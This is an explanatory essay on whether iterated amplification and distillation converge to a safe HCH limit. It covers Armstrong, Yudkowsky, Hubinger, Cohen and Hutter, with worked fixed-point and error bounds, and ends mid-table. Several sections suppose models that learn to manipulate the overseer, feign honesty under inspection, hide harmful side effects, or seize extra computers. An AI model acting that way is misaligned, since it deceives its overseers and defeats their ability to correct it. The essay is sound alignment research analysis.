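Dai's reply gives the induction a better-defined property to preserve, but it does less to answer Armstrong's worry about what training rewards. Suppose the human asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops as soon as one offers a plan he likes. Distillation then favours models that quickly produce plans he likes, and Armstrong expects that after a few more rounds the models could be very good at manipulating him. By then the human can't fix the problem, because the models he would use to investigate it are corrupted too. Inspecting models for corruption can have the same effect, because it rewards those that appear honest,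 and appearing honest may be easier for a corrupted model than for an honest one.

Zhu had accepted a milder version of this problem, in which an assistant might lead its operator to a terrible conclusion without trying to manipulate him, using only reasoning he approves of. Zhu calls this potentially severe but not a dealbreaker, because a very capable human assistant could do the same, and Christiano isn't trying to prevent that kind of bad outcome. That argument doesn't answer Armstrong's version, in which training makes the models more manipulative with each round.

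Armstrong concludes that the rounds amount to a random walk through possible minds, with no reason to expect a good destination. If Christiano's basin exists, the walk isn't random, because corrigible models steer their successors back towards the overseer's preferences. The induction therefore works only if the basin exists and this correction is stronger than the pressure to produce whatever the overseer likes. Christiano argues that the correction happens, but he doesn't compare its strength with that of the pressure.

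Armstrong is less pessimistic about a small number of rounds. He could imagine a human with copies of the tenth model working out human preferences better than that human alone, or than Armstrong himself. That would be a way to get help with the alignment problem, and he would have critiqued a scheme with that aim very differently.

### Christiano's view since 2021

In August 2019, Paul Christiano was relatively optimistic about iterated amplification, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He thought its subproblems would probably matter in the future even if it wasn't the answer to AI safety. Some time after March 2021, a reader asked whether anyone was still pursuing the approach. Christiano answered in *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* that it was still a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but that nobody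 had fully worked it out and every version was unsatisfactory in some way. He called it a research direction rather than an algorithm.

Christiano also saw limits on what models trained this way could do. One is on the size of the tree of subquestions that a model's answer implicitly depends on. He still thought this tree could be arbitrarily large relative to the overseer, but it now seemed to him that the models' capability limits its size. He had discussed some of these issues before 2018, but did not know then whether they would require small adjustments or a fundamental change. If the limit holds, HCH of unrestricted size is a poor guide to what a real series of models can achieve.

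These limits led him to another training method, imitative generalization. He considered it closely continuous with iterated amplification and based on very similar assumptions, and he wrote that HCH limits its capabilities in basically the same way. Imitative generalization didn't handle every case either, and he was then working on the hardest ones. He describes both methods as training strategies. In his research, he proposes a strategy that seems to avoid catastrophe in every case identified so far, then looks for a case where it fails. So his move to other methods doesn't mean he rejected the induction.

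Christiano contrasts iterated amplification with recursive reward modelling, in which people judge a model's actions after seeing the results. The model can then use ideas that its overseer couldn't have recognized as good in advance, so it can be more capable. But a group of weaker agents must then keep a stronger one under control, which step 3 of the induction was designed to avoid. Christiano thought this might work until long after AI had transformed the world, but he wasn't comfortable relying on it in his own research.

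*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026) rejects iterated amplification as a dead end but tries to save the idea of approval. It proposes that an agent should judge a plan by whether its supervisor would approve of it now, before the plan can affect the supervisor's opinion. A plan to brainwash the supervisor would then score badly, even if it would win approval later. There would be too many plans for people to judge, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the supervisor. This substitute may make mistakes or be unable to judge ideas the supervisor doesn't understand. Christiano's answer was to strengthen the supervisor with each round of amplification. The post expresses doubt that this would work and offers no complete replacement.

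## The view that inexact imitation loses the guarantee

Hubinger's argument covers a model that matches its target perfectly, while Christiano hopes to keep models safe without a perfect match. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether a slightly inexact copy would keep the safety of a perfect one. He warned that he might be criticizing his own misunderstanding of the scheme, and the text includes Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

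### What an exact copy would give

Yudkowsky thinks the most interesting idea in amplification is that exact imitation avoids the usual dangers of reinforcement learning. If an AI copies a good person exactly, its outputs have exactly the same properties as that person's outputs. He was fairly comfortable with the idea of giving enormous power to Christiano or the researcher Carl Shulman, so he would have been equally comfortable giving it to an exact copy of either. He would not have the same trust in an AI that learned to maximize their approval.

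He explains the difference with his "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run the program, check the cube and count the moves. Checking that the program does nothing else is much harder. In his example, the program also manipulates the computer's memory so that the machine sends out mobile phone signals. Developers can write a training score for whether a program solves the cube, but they can't write a simple one for whether it does so without any hidden purpose. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer avoids this problem, because she wouldn't have hidden a transmitter in her program.

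Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he didn't think it was plausible, and his approach didn't rely on it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to know how quickly the guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less exact.

### Three senses of "near"

Yudkowsky thinks the answer depends on what "near" means, and he considers three possibilities.

The copy might be near the person if closeness is measured by the distance between their outputs. An engineer might write 500 words of instructions for a chemical plant, and the copy might write the same instructions but leave out the word "not" before "open the valve", so that the texts differ by only one word. A random error would rarely fall on the one word that matters, but a system searching for a harmful change could find it. Yudkowsky expects the guarantee to disappear very quickly under this measure if something clever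 chooses the errors.

Alternatively, the copy might behave exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber". Yudkowsky thinks this would preserve the guarantee fairly well. The copy might write a slower program for the Rubik's Cube, but a small loss of intelligence wouldn't make it want to hide a transmitter. He adds that the copy must differ from Christiano in no other way, and that we must know this for certain. Comparing answers can't establish either condition, because a slightly duller Christiano and something pretending to be him could give the same answers to every question we check.

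In the third sense, the copy passes the Turing test, so a human judge can't tell it from a person. Yudkowsky says this loses the guarantee completely, because the test rules out only the differences a human can detect. He says the differences a human can't detect cover "an enormous amount of lethal territory". For the same reason, he doesn't think people can make an untrusted superintelligence safe by reading its outputs and removing anything that looks bad.

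The loss in imitation training is close to the first sense. Lower loss means fewer or smaller differences, but developers can't tell from it whether the remaining differences are honest mistakes. The second sense keeps the guarantee because it specifies what kind of error the copy makes.

### Why copying a person may be harder than outdoing one

Yudkowsky also argues that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. Building a Go program that a scholar couldn't distinguish from the historical master Shuusaku would be harder than building one that could beat him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because she would need all the calculator's abilities as well as her own. One reader's explanation was that far fewer ways of doing a task are indistinguishable from a particular person's than are equally good.

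Yudkowsky concludes that an AI able to pass a strict Turing test would probably be smarter than anyone on Earth. For amplification, this creates two difficulties:

- People could build dangerous AI of other kinds before they could build an AI capable of faithful imitation, and the gap between the two might be long.
- The AI that learns to imitate would itself be a powerful system that nobody had aligned. Developers can't use amplification to make it safe, because amplification can't start without it.

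The model must also learn to imitate a human together with her assistants, which takes more ability than imitating the human alone. Developers could accept a weaker model that imitates less exactly, but they would then have to find out how much of the guarantee still holds.

Christiano replied that he totally agreed that exact imitation is difficult, and that this was why he needed other solutions. He said that if someone convinced him they were impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

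Yudkowsky later applied similar reasoning to language models in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, arguing that predicting human text is a harder task than being a human. A critic agreed that training on internet text needn't stop at human-level intelligence, but called some of the reasoning confused or wrong. Yudkowsky granted that GPT-4 was still less smart than a human in many ways. So a model can learn a useful amount of a task even if doing it perfectly would require superhuman ability. His argument rules out easy exact imitation, but it doesn't establish how capable a rough imitation must be to be useful.

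### D-imitations and DD-imitations

Amplification makes copies of copies, so Yudkowsky introduced terms for them. He uses *D* for the degree of imperfection that a scheme allows, and calls an imitation with that much imperfection a D-imitation. A DD-imitation is a model that imitates, with the same degree of imperfection, a whole system of many D-imitations working together. In the example of summing eight numbers, M1 would be a D-imitation of the human, and M2 would be a DD-imitation because it learns from a human who consults M1.

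He said he would start to take a practical interest in the scheme if he believed four things about these imitations. One of them involves a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop other projects from ending the world with unaligned AI.

| What Yudkowsky would need to believe | Why he doubts it | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AIs able to learn D- and DD-imitations before unaligned AIs end the world | Imitating people this well takes a very powerful AI | Perfect imitation is implausible, so the scheme must work with poor imitations |
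| Both kinds of imitation reliably keep the goodness of the people they copy | Many kinds of small error destroy it | Oversight should exclude harmful optimization, leaving errors that only reduce competence |
| Together, D-imitations can perform a pivotal act while their good intentions still guide the whole, and DD-imitations keep this property | A group can carry out a process that none of its members understands | They disagree about how far people can divide up mental work, and experiments on simple tasks could help to settle this |
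| People can trust one powerful AI to do the imitating, or get honest imitation from many untrustworthy AIs at an acceptable cost | A method for the first could align a powerful AI directly, and the second seems far too expensive | Better sampling could cut the cost, but verification and transparency look more promising than large groups of AIs |

The overhead in the last row comes from an idea that Christiano suggested in an earlier conversation. Developers would train a million different predictors and hope that at least one simply tried to predict people faithfully. Wherever the predictors disagreed, developers would ask a real person and discard those that had predicted badly.

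Yudkowsky estimated how many tests this would take. A dishonest predictor can shift a tiny probability, say 0.0001%, from the honest answers to a harmful message, which would eventually come up. Each test against a real person then lowers the predictor's odds, relative to an honest one, by about one part in a million. A million tests lower them by a factor of about 2.7, and seven million by a factor of about 1,000. Some dishonest predictors would also gain an advantage by luck, so he doubled the figure to 14 million. Each test requires a person to think for a day, so 14 million tests would take about 38,000 years of human work. He wasn't sure of the calculation, but thought developers might need this many tests for every bad predictor.

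Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of tests per bad predictor would be enough. He agreed that a scheme would be useless if it made AI a million times slower, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom it. But he had already become pessimistic about using a large group of predictors, so Yudkowsky's estimate counts against a method that Christiano no longer favoured.

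### Less competent but not hostile

Christiano's answer to the second row matters most for inexact imitation. He argues that specific optimization pressures inside an AI system make it unaligned, so each round of his induction has to add ability without adding harmful optimization. He expects the imperfect imitations to "mess up all over the place", but he aims to ensure that an agent can be much less intelligent than its target without becoming unaligned.

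In terms of Yudkowsky's three senses, Christiano wants every error to resemble the missing IQ points. He proposes two safeguards. In the first, informed oversight, a smarter agent examines the weaker agent's thinking for harmful side effects, such as the hidden transmitter. The two agents might share part of their neural network to make this easier. The second safeguard is to find out when an agent is most likely to behave badly, or to understand its internals well enough to show that it won't. Christiano considers both hard problems.

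A reader objected that there is obviously pressure to be unaligned, since even people who work for other people have conflicting interests. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal and that he had never claimed to have done it. He listed three ways it could return:

- The humans might deliberately use powerful optimization to stay competitive, and be unable to align it.
- Memetic selection might take hold among the humans.
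- Harmful goal-seeking might sometimes appear in a human's own behaviour, either at random or in particular situations.

Rohin Shah, who summarized the debate in his *Alignment Newsletter*, was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if researchers had strong tools for interpreting neural networks, but much less optimistic if those tools weren't enough.

Another reader suggested that corrigible assistants don't have to be close copies. He and Christiano had imagined humans trying their hardest to help an alien species without causing a catastrophe. Christiano thought humans could do this with some reasonable training. The reader first suspected that they would need to know countless details about the aliens, but he later came closer to Christiano's view, because there seem to be few ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are easy to recognize. He thought the answer probably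 depended on whether Christiano's broad basin of corrigibility exists. If it does, a D-imitation can get a lot wrong and still accept correction, but otherwise distillation will probably destroy corrigibility.

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against a scheme that relies on imitation alone. Christiano's version answers the objection only if the overseer can recognize harmful optimization. Christiano described how he hoped to achieve this, but he had no working method.

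### The 2021 exchange

Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (November 2021) outlines an eight-step plan for aligning "prosaic" AI, meaning AI built with current machine learning methods. He said the plan might well fail but could succeed by a wide margin. The first step is to describe a simple class of agents that can do everything people want from advanced AI but never have a reason to deceive. His best guess was a "myopic" agent, which cares only about its next action. For example, it might care only about giving the answer HCH would give.

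Edouard Harris tried to restate the argument in the comments. Suppose Bob is clever and wants the best for humanity. If people could run a copy of his brain a million times faster, the copy would have a million years to think about AI safety for every year that passed outside. Nobody can copy a brain, but people might train a model on Bob's behaviour and run that instead. Harris assumed Yudkowsky would mainly object that it is hard to find a Bob whom people could trust this much.

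Yudkowsky objected that the "imitated Bobs are imperfect" and would kill everyone if scaled up to do vast amounts of work. He said a copy good enough to replace an army of Bobs would arrive many years after some other AI had ended the world. Harris asked whether he meant that the greatest risk comes from copying errors, even random ones. Yudkowsky said this was closer to his view. He added that even a faithful simulation of Bob would eventually break if people used it in complicated enough ways, but that HCH schemes would fail long before then.

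This goes beyond his 2018 argument that output distance was a poor guarantee against errors that something clever had chosen. He didn't explain in the thread why random errors would be lethal too. A random error could produce a bad answer, but an imperfect Bob would kill everyone only if many such errors combined harmfully or the copying produced a system with its own aims.

Hubinger accepted the objection to "straightforward imitative amplification". A model trained that way probably has an objective that happens to produce behaviour like Bob's. But he rejected the objection to his own plan, because the plan doesn't treat similar behaviour as enough.

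He also thought that a model could sincerely try to imitate an amplified Bob and still be dangerous. For instance, it might seize more computers to work out Bob's answers more accurately. His plan therefore needs an agent whose objective covers only the actions it outputs, not the state of the world. Extra computers have no value to such an agent. He cited a proof by Alex Turner that the general incentive to seek resources disappears when an objective depends on an agent's actions and observations instead of on the world. Hubinger said this still left some problems unsolved, including the possibility that a myopic agent would create non-myopic ones.

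Richard Ngo asked why a model that learned to imitate HCH wouldn't simply adopt HCH's long-term goals, since it would have to make long-term plans anyway. Hubinger agreed that training a model only to imitate HCH would most likely give it the wrong objective. The later steps of his plan are meant to prevent this by having developers inspect the model early in training, before it could deceive them, and then check that further training keeps it in the safe class.

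Hubinger and Yudkowsky both doubted that a model would be safe just because it resembled a safe target. They disagreed about whether people could find a kind of agent that imitates safely. Hubinger expected this to be one of the easier steps in his plan, whereas Yudkowsky thought the other steps were uninteresting compared with this one. Hubinger also conceded that HCH was probably not capable enough for a pivotal act, so his plan would eventually need a different target even if the imitation worked.

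### The case that imitating humans is safe

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans with such control would allow everyone to die. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any person. Training discourages such obvious differences, so they think anyone who predicts extinction must carefully defend every step of the argument.

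Cohen and Hutter are partly addressing a different question from Yudkowsky. His third sense of "near" concerns what a human judge can notice, whereas they consider a learner trained to predict human actions, and its training may pick up differences that a judge would miss. Their conclusion is also narrower than the guarantee he wanted against every harmful hidden property. They argue only that the imitator won't take over the world and let humanity die out.

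Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments against their view, two of which come from Yudkowsky. In one, he argues that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, so part of it will have the goal of predicting accurately, and that part might try to take over the world to get more resources for the task. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever seen its choices affect a single computation, which ends when the prediction comes out, so the simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices affect nothing else. Even if it knows a great deal about Earth, it has no reason to think it can act there.

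Yudkowsky also argues that a system able to simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to make plans. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that it leads to a takeover. Part of the imitator might work out which emails someone would need to send to get computers manufactured, but nobody has shown that any part of the imitator would send them.

They also respond to David Krueger's suggestion that a model might learn "do this as well as possible" instead of "do this as a human would" because the first rule is simpler. They point out that the model has to fit all the human behaviour in its training data, and no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world. Another of the six arguments came from Christiano, who considered it only possibly correct. They admit that part of their reply to the argument that a model might hide its objective during training depends on the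 neural network's design and isn't decisive.

The appeal to history is weaker than it seems because no person has ever had a realistic chance to control all of humanity, so history doesn't show what people would do with one. This matters less for a model with roughly human abilities, which wouldn't have the chance either, but it matters a great deal for amplification, which is meant to produce abilities that no single human has.

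Cohen and Hutter consider copying a human, but not copying an amplified system. Their argument applies quite well to M1, which learns from a human working alone, but less well to later models. A human still writes every answer in the later models' training data, but she may base it on her assistants' work, which she could neither do nor check by herself. When she does, the behaviour of ordinary people is poor evidence about whether the amplified system they imitate is safe.

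*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, also rates the two methods separately, in a table of how easily a main AI system could exploit the helper models that people use to train or check it. Ordinary imitation learning is rated "medium" and imitative amplification "high". These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they fit the concern that adding model assistants creates weaknesses that copying a human doesn't have.

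Cohen and Hutter's conclusion also doesn't cover an imitator that developers then train with rewards, as Christiano's preferred form of distillation would require. Developers often try to keep such a system safe by penalizing it for behaving too differently from a model that only predicts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty becomes unreliable when the predictive model is a learned imitation of a trusted policy.

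## Whether repeated training reaches HCH

Yudkowsky's objections concern copies that are slightly wrong, but the argument that training leads to HCH has a gap even if the copying is perfect. Hubinger starts from a model M that already gives the same answers as Amp(M). He doesn't show that repeated training ever produces such a model, or that only one exists. To separate this problem from copying errors and missing training questions, suppose each model copies its target exactly on every possible question.

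### When every chain of questions ends

Training reaches HCH on any question whose subquestions eventually run out. The proof sorts questions by depth. A question has depth 0 if the human answers it alone, and depth at most k if every subquestion she asks has depth at most k − 1. In the example of the eight numbers, adding a pair has depth 0, adding four numbers has depth 1, and adding all eight has depth 2. HCH gives a definite answer to any question of finite depth, because the tree ends with humans who work alone.

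The claim is that after n + 1 rounds, the model agrees with HCH on every question of depth at most n, whatever the starting model M0 was. The proof is an induction on n:

1. M1 copies a human who can consult M0. When a question has depth 0, she doesn't use M0, so she gives the same answer as the top human in HCH, and M1 learns it. The claim holds for n = 0.
2. Suppose the claim holds for some n, so M(n+1) agrees with HCH on every question of depth at most n. Give a question of depth at most n + 1 to a human who consults M(n+1).
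3. Her first subquestion depends only on the question in front of her, so the top human in HCH would ask the same one. It has depth at most n, so M(n+1) replies as HCH would. Since she gets the same reply, she asks the same second subquestion, and this continues until she has all her replies.
4. She has now seen exactly what the top human in HCH would see, so she writes the same answer. M(n+2) copies it, and the claim holds for n + 1.

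The third step is needed because a later subquestion can depend on an earlier reply. One task in Christiano and colleagues' experiments resembles following a card through a series of identical shuffles. To find where the card is after four shuffles, H asks where it is after two. If the reply is position 9, H asks where two shuffles would send a card in position 9. A wrong first reply would make H ask about the wrong position. The amplified system quickly mastered questions about two or three shuffles, which need no help from the model, and the model mastered questions about more shuffles later.

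The same proof works for a human whose answers vary, if the model gives each answer with the same probability as the human and generates a fresh answer each time it is consulted.

Because M0 doesn't matter, training can also recover from a change of method. Suppose that halfway through the project, the people who supply the answers discover a better way to split questions. HCH doesn't include this kind of learning, since it amplifies a person as she is at one moment. But the current model can serve as a new M0, and n + 1 more rounds will make it match HCH for the improved human on questions of depth at most n.

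If no question is deeper than D, M(D+1) agrees with HCH on every question, and further rounds change nothing. If there is no maximum depth, each question of finite depth still settles eventually, but at any stage of training some deeper questions may not have settled.

The number of training rounds needed depends on the depth of the tree, not on how many people it contains. Ten rounds of perfect training would reproduce the answers of the vast ten-level tree that Christiano discussed. The depth depends heavily on how the human splits questions. If she adds 1,024 numbers by repeatedly cutting the list in half, the question has depth 9 and training needs ten rounds. If she asks for the sum of all but the last number and then adds the last one, training needs 1,023 rounds.

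Depth can also grow much faster than the length of the question. Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* describes a human who follows a machine's computation one step at a time. To find the machine's state after step i, she asks about its state after step i − 1 and about the symbols next to the one it is reading, then uses the answers to work out one step. She can describe step 0 without help. Every chain of questions ends, so a perfect model could solve any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. But the step number 1,000,000,000,000 has only thirteen digits, and a question about that step has a depth of one trillion. At one round per second, training would take about 32,000 years to reach that depth.

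### When a question leads back to itself

The induction assumes that humans eventually answer without the model's help. Suppose instead that a human always passes a yes-or-no question to the model unchanged and repeats its reply. Amp(M) then gives the same answer as M for any M, so every answer is a fixed point and training never changes M0's answer. The imitation loss starts at its minimum, so the developers would see no sign of a problem.

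Now suppose the human reverses the model's reply. If M0 answers yes, M1 answers no, M2 answers yes, and the answers alternate forever. No definite answer is a fixed point, because reversing it changes it. A model that says yes half the time is a fixed point, but training reaches it only if it starts there. For example, if a model says yes 20% of the time, the next says yes 80% of the time, and the one after that says yes 20% of the time again.

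More sensible habits can cause trouble too. Suppose the human asks three copies of the model the same question and takes the majority answer. If each copy independently says yes with probability p, the majority says yes with probability 3p² − 2p³. This formula leaves probabilities of 0, ½ and 1 unchanged. Voting makes the model more consistent, but M0 determines which answer it becomes consistent about. Here is what happens when M0 says yes 20% of the time:

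| What the human does | Chance of yes after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Fixed points | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the reply | 20%, 20%, 20% | Every probability | Stays at 20% |
| Reverses the reply | 80%, 20%, 80% | 50% | Alternates for ever |
| Takes the majority of three replies | 10.4%, 3.0%, 0.3% | 0%, 50% and 100% | Approaches 0% |

Averaging successive models can stop the alternation. If the new model uses the old model's answer half the time and the reversed answer half the time, a 20% chance of answering yes becomes 50% in one step. As a related precaution, Christiano and colleagues had H consult a running average of the model over about 1,000 training batches instead of the latest version, and early experiments suggested that this made training more stable. Averaging can't help the human who repeats replies, because averaging identical answers doesn't change them. It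 doesn't help the reversing human much either, since a model that answers yes half the time gives her no information about the question.

Loops are harder to notice when they pass through several questions. To estimate what a house is worth, one human might ask how much a bank would lend against it. The human who receives that question might ask what the house is worth. In the comments on paulfchristiano's post about HCH, Vaniver suggested sending each subquestion with the list of questions that led to it. The second human would then see that someone was already trying to value the house, and could reply that he didn't know how to make progress. Richard Kennaway proposed that a human should ask only questions "smaller" than his own. The ordering of questions by size must not allow an endless series of smaller questions.

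A budget, such as Ought's limit on the total number of calls to humans, can force the questions to end even when nobody can say which ones are smaller. If the limit is n and each human has to divide the remaining calls among her subquestions, no chain can contain more than n humans, so the induction applies. The answer may still depend on the budget. The human who reverses replies gives her own answer with one call, the opposite with two, and her own again with three, so her answer never settles as the budget grows.

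Some loops are useful. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues used a program in place of H to find the shortest route between two points in a network. To find the first step from x towards y, the program sends that same question to the model. It then gets a second suggestion, either another output from the model or a random neighbour of x. If only one suggestion is a neighbour of x, the program returns it. If both are, it returns the one closer to y, and if neither is, it picks a random neighbour.

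The model learned the task even though this question has no finite depth. The program can correctly check whether two points are neighbours, and it replaces a poor suggestion when it finds a better one. Without the random neighbours, the model might keep a poor first step indefinitely.

### Answers that reproduce themselves

Some fixed points would be worse than a wrong yes-or-no answer. The LessWrong user cousin_it, who suggested the self-repeating brainwashing text, also imagined an HCH that is irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Each human could accept this belief from the human below and pass it on, and nobody could check it. cousin_it asked whether an approximation would lead to the right fixed point.

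Christiano replied that ruling out a bad one would take work, and that he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

Requiring every chain of questions to end partly removes M0's influence. Suppose M0 answers every question with the brainwashing text, and no human who reads it can resist. In the first round, the human who adds 7 and 2 doesn't consult M0, so she never sees the text and writes 9. M1 therefore learns to add pairs of numbers correctly. In the second round, a human can add four numbers without seeing the text, and M2 learns from her. Each round removes the text from the answers to questions one level deeper.

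The text can persist through repeated training if the human checks everything with the model. After adding 7 and 2, she might ask whether the answer is really 9, and the next human might ask someone else to verify that check. If every human does this, even this simple sum leads to an endless chain of questions. To prevent this, the instructions must tell the humans which questions to answer alone.

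Making sure that every chain of questions ends removes only the bad answers that come from M0. If a human somewhere in a finite tree writes a brainwashing text herself, HCH contains that text, and perfect training will reproduce it.

### A condition for a single limit

When questions lead back to themselves, training still has a single limit if each round of amplification makes any two models more alike. To state this precisely, take one question and find the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of answers. Statisticians call this the total variation distance, and it runs from 0 to 1. Let d(M, M′) be the largest such distance over all questions (or, if there is no largest, the smallest number that none of them exceeds). The condition is that, for some number γ below 1 and every pair of models,

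d(Amp(M), Amp(M′)) ≤ γ × d(M, M′)

Mathematicians call an operation with this property a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point. There can't be two, because amplification would leave the distance between them unchanged, but it must also multiply that distance by at most γ, which is less than 1. A fixed point exists because the changes from one round to the next shrink at least as fast as the powers of γ, so the models converge to a limit M*. After n rounds, the model's distance from M* is at most γⁿ times its starting distance. Any starting model gets within 0.01 of the limit after 44 rounds if γ = 0.9, or after seven if γ = 0.5.

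The human who repeats replies and the human who reverses them both narrowly fail this condition. If one model answers yes 20% of the time and another 30%, each human's rate of answering yes will still differ by ten percentage points depending on which model they consult, so γ would have to be 1.

Suppose each human now answers alone one time in ten, and her unaided answer is yes. Both cases become contractions with γ = 0.9, so training has a single limit in each, whatever the starting model. The limit is a model that always says yes if the human repeats replies, and one that says yes about 53% of the time if she reverses them. Neither limit is better than what the human could do alone.

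The condition limits how much the human can rely on the model. Suppose she asks at most b subquestions, and changing one reply shifts the probabilities of her final answers by at most s, again measured by total variation distance. Amplification then multiplies the distance between two models by at most b × s. This guarantees a contraction if b × s is below 1, so a human who asks ten subquestions would need s below 0.1.

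Addition doesn't meet this requirement. The human asks for two subtotals, and changing either one always changes her total, so b × s = 2. Amplification still works for addition because the lists get shorter. We can show this by dividing a difference on a question at depth k by 4ᵏ. Moving up one level can double the difference, but the extra division by 4 leaves it half as large. By this measure, amplification is a contraction with γ = ½.

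So a human can rely completely on the model's replies if she only asks it questions easier than the one she is answering. If a chain of questions can return to the original one, she may have to limit how much she relies on the replies, which also limits what she gains from them. In the extreme case, she ignores the model altogether, and training reaches its limit in one round, but the model only learns to copy what she can do unaided.

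*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) gives similar results for models trained repeatedly on their own outputs, after people with different preferences have selected among them. If people choose from a finite pool and training includes enough data from a fixed reference source, each round is a contraction with one fixed point. Without the reference data, the process still converges but is unstable under bounded changes to the rewards. In amplification, answers that the human produces alone might play a similar role to the reference data. But the result doesn't apply directly, because a human in amplification writes new answers instead of only selecting outputs.

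Reinforcement learning shows why a proof for exact training may not apply to a neural network. Christiano and colleagues compare amplification to a close analogue of the Bellman update, which estimates an action's value from its immediate reward and a discounted estimate of what follows. If a table stores a separate estimate for every action in every situation, the discount makes the update a contraction. Larger problems require approximations, and Young and Sutton (2020) give simple examples in which learning with them can cycle between policies forever, have several fixed points, or settle on the worst policy that the approximation allows. The algorithms in these examples also favour actions with high estimated values, which imitation doesn't do, so the examples don't establish that amplification would fail in the same ways.

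### Hubinger's conditions

Hubinger writes that imitative amplification "limits to the fixed point of the Amp operator", which assumes that the operator has only one fixed point. For training to reach it, he requires perfect prediction on all inputs, unlimited resources, and a training set that developers keep enlarging.

These conditions fit the induction well. Perfect prediction lets each model copy its target, and covering all inputs ensures it learns the subquestions as well as the main question. Unlimited time allows enough rounds for questions of any finite depth. Enlarging the training set lets developers add deeper questions as the model becomes ready for them, while keeping the easier ones. For example, the model learns nothing useful about addition from the full list of eight numbers until the third round, when the human can first find their sum.

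But Hubinger's conditions don't exclude loops. Even with unlimited data, a human who asks the model the same question and repeats its reply will preserve whatever M0 said. Hubinger's argument repeatedly replaces the model with a human who consults a model. If the chain of questions ends, only humans eventually remain, but in a loop every replacement leaves another model to replace. To conclude that training reaches HCH, we also need to know that the questions end, or that something else, such as a contraction, leaves only one possible limit.

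Hubinger acknowledges that an infinite training distribution is impossible in practice. He compares two schemes, one in which the overseer inspects the model from time to time and one that trains the model directly on the overseer's judgment of its safety. Both should have the same theoretical limit, but they may behave quite differently with finite data, so knowing the limit gives developers little help in choosing between them.

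### The fixed point for a real predictor

HCH satisfies M = Amp(M), where Amp(M) is a human who answers questions by consulting M. With a real prediction algorithm P, the corresponding fixed point is Christiano's HCHᴾ, which satisfies M = P(Amp(M)). HCHᴾ is therefore P's prediction of what a human consulting HCHᴾ will answer. This is defined differently from P(HCH), which is P's prediction of what HCH will answer.

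Suppose P computes the correct answer but always rounds it down to a multiple of five. The human still correctly adds whatever numbers she receives.

| | Totals for the four pairs | Totals for each half | Total for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCH | 9, 6, 11, 10 | 15, 21 | 36 |
| P's prediction of HCH | 5, 5, 10, 10 | 15, 20 | 35 |
| HCHᴾ | 5, 5, 10, 10 | 10, 20 | 30 |

When P predicts HCH, it rounds the correct total of 36 down to 35. In HCHᴾ, the human receives subtotals that P has rounded down, so her total is 30.

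Christiano considers HCHᴾ easier to implement. Developers can record a human's answers while she consults the current model, then train P on those answers. They can't collect answers from HCH in the same way.

Another reader of his post, Rafael Harth, defined HCHᴾ as the limit of a sequence. P first learns to predict the human alone, and each later version learns from the one before. Reaching the limit would take infinitely many training steps. The sequence also has to converge, which it doesn't when the human reverses every reply.

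If P's errors follow a fixed rule, as in the rounding example, the induction works with HCHᴾ in place of HCH. Three rounds produce the total of 30, and further rounds leave it unchanged. A neural network is less predictable because its answer to one question depends on its training on many others. Learning to add eight numbers might change its totals for pairs, even though the human's answers for pairs have stayed the same. The human would then use the changed totals to answer harder questions in the next round. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the model that predicts H's choices also had to keep learning, because the replies it received changed throughout training. Training could therefore drift or cycle even if every chain of questions ends.

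## Errors on the training questions

A neural network's copying errors are more scattered than those of a rule that always rounds down, and developers may know only how often they occur. They can measure this rate, called the error on the training distribution, by giving the model and the assisted human the same new questions, in the proportions used in training, and counting how often their answers differ.

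Suppose M disagrees with Amp(M), the human assisted by M, on 0.1% of the training questions. The approximation claim is about how closely M matches HCH, and M can still disagree with HCH on most hard questions. This can happen even if every chain of questions ends and M matches the assisted human as often on the subquestions in the tree as on the rest of its training questions.

### How small errors add up

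Let ε be the chance that a newly trained model answers differently from the human it learned from, and let b be the largest number of subquestions she asks. Let e(k) be the highest chance, after enough rounds of training, that the model's answer differs from HCH's on a question of depth k. At depth 0, the human works alone, as she would in HCH, so only a copying error can cause a difference, and e(0) is at most ε.

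A deeper question can go wrong in two ways. The model may miscopy the human's answer, which has a chance of ε. Or the human may write something HCH wouldn't, because at least one of her b replies was wrong. Each reply is wrong with a chance of at most e(k − 1), so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most b times that. Adding the two gives

e(k) ≤ ε + b × e(k − 1)

and applying this at every level gives

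e(k) ≤ ε × (1 + b + b² + … + bᵏ)

The sum in brackets is the number of humans in a full HCH tree. If each human asks three subquestions and the depth is 6, the tree has 1,093 humans. If ε is 0.1%, the bound is 109%, which is too high to rule anything out.

The bound is too high because it counts a failure twice when two errors occur together. If the errors are independent and any one of them is fatal, the final answer is right only when all 1,093 copies are right. The chance of that is 0.999^1,093, or about 34%, so the tree fails about 66% of the time.

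| Depth | Humans in the tree | Chance of failure if ε = 0.1% | Copying error that keeps failure at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
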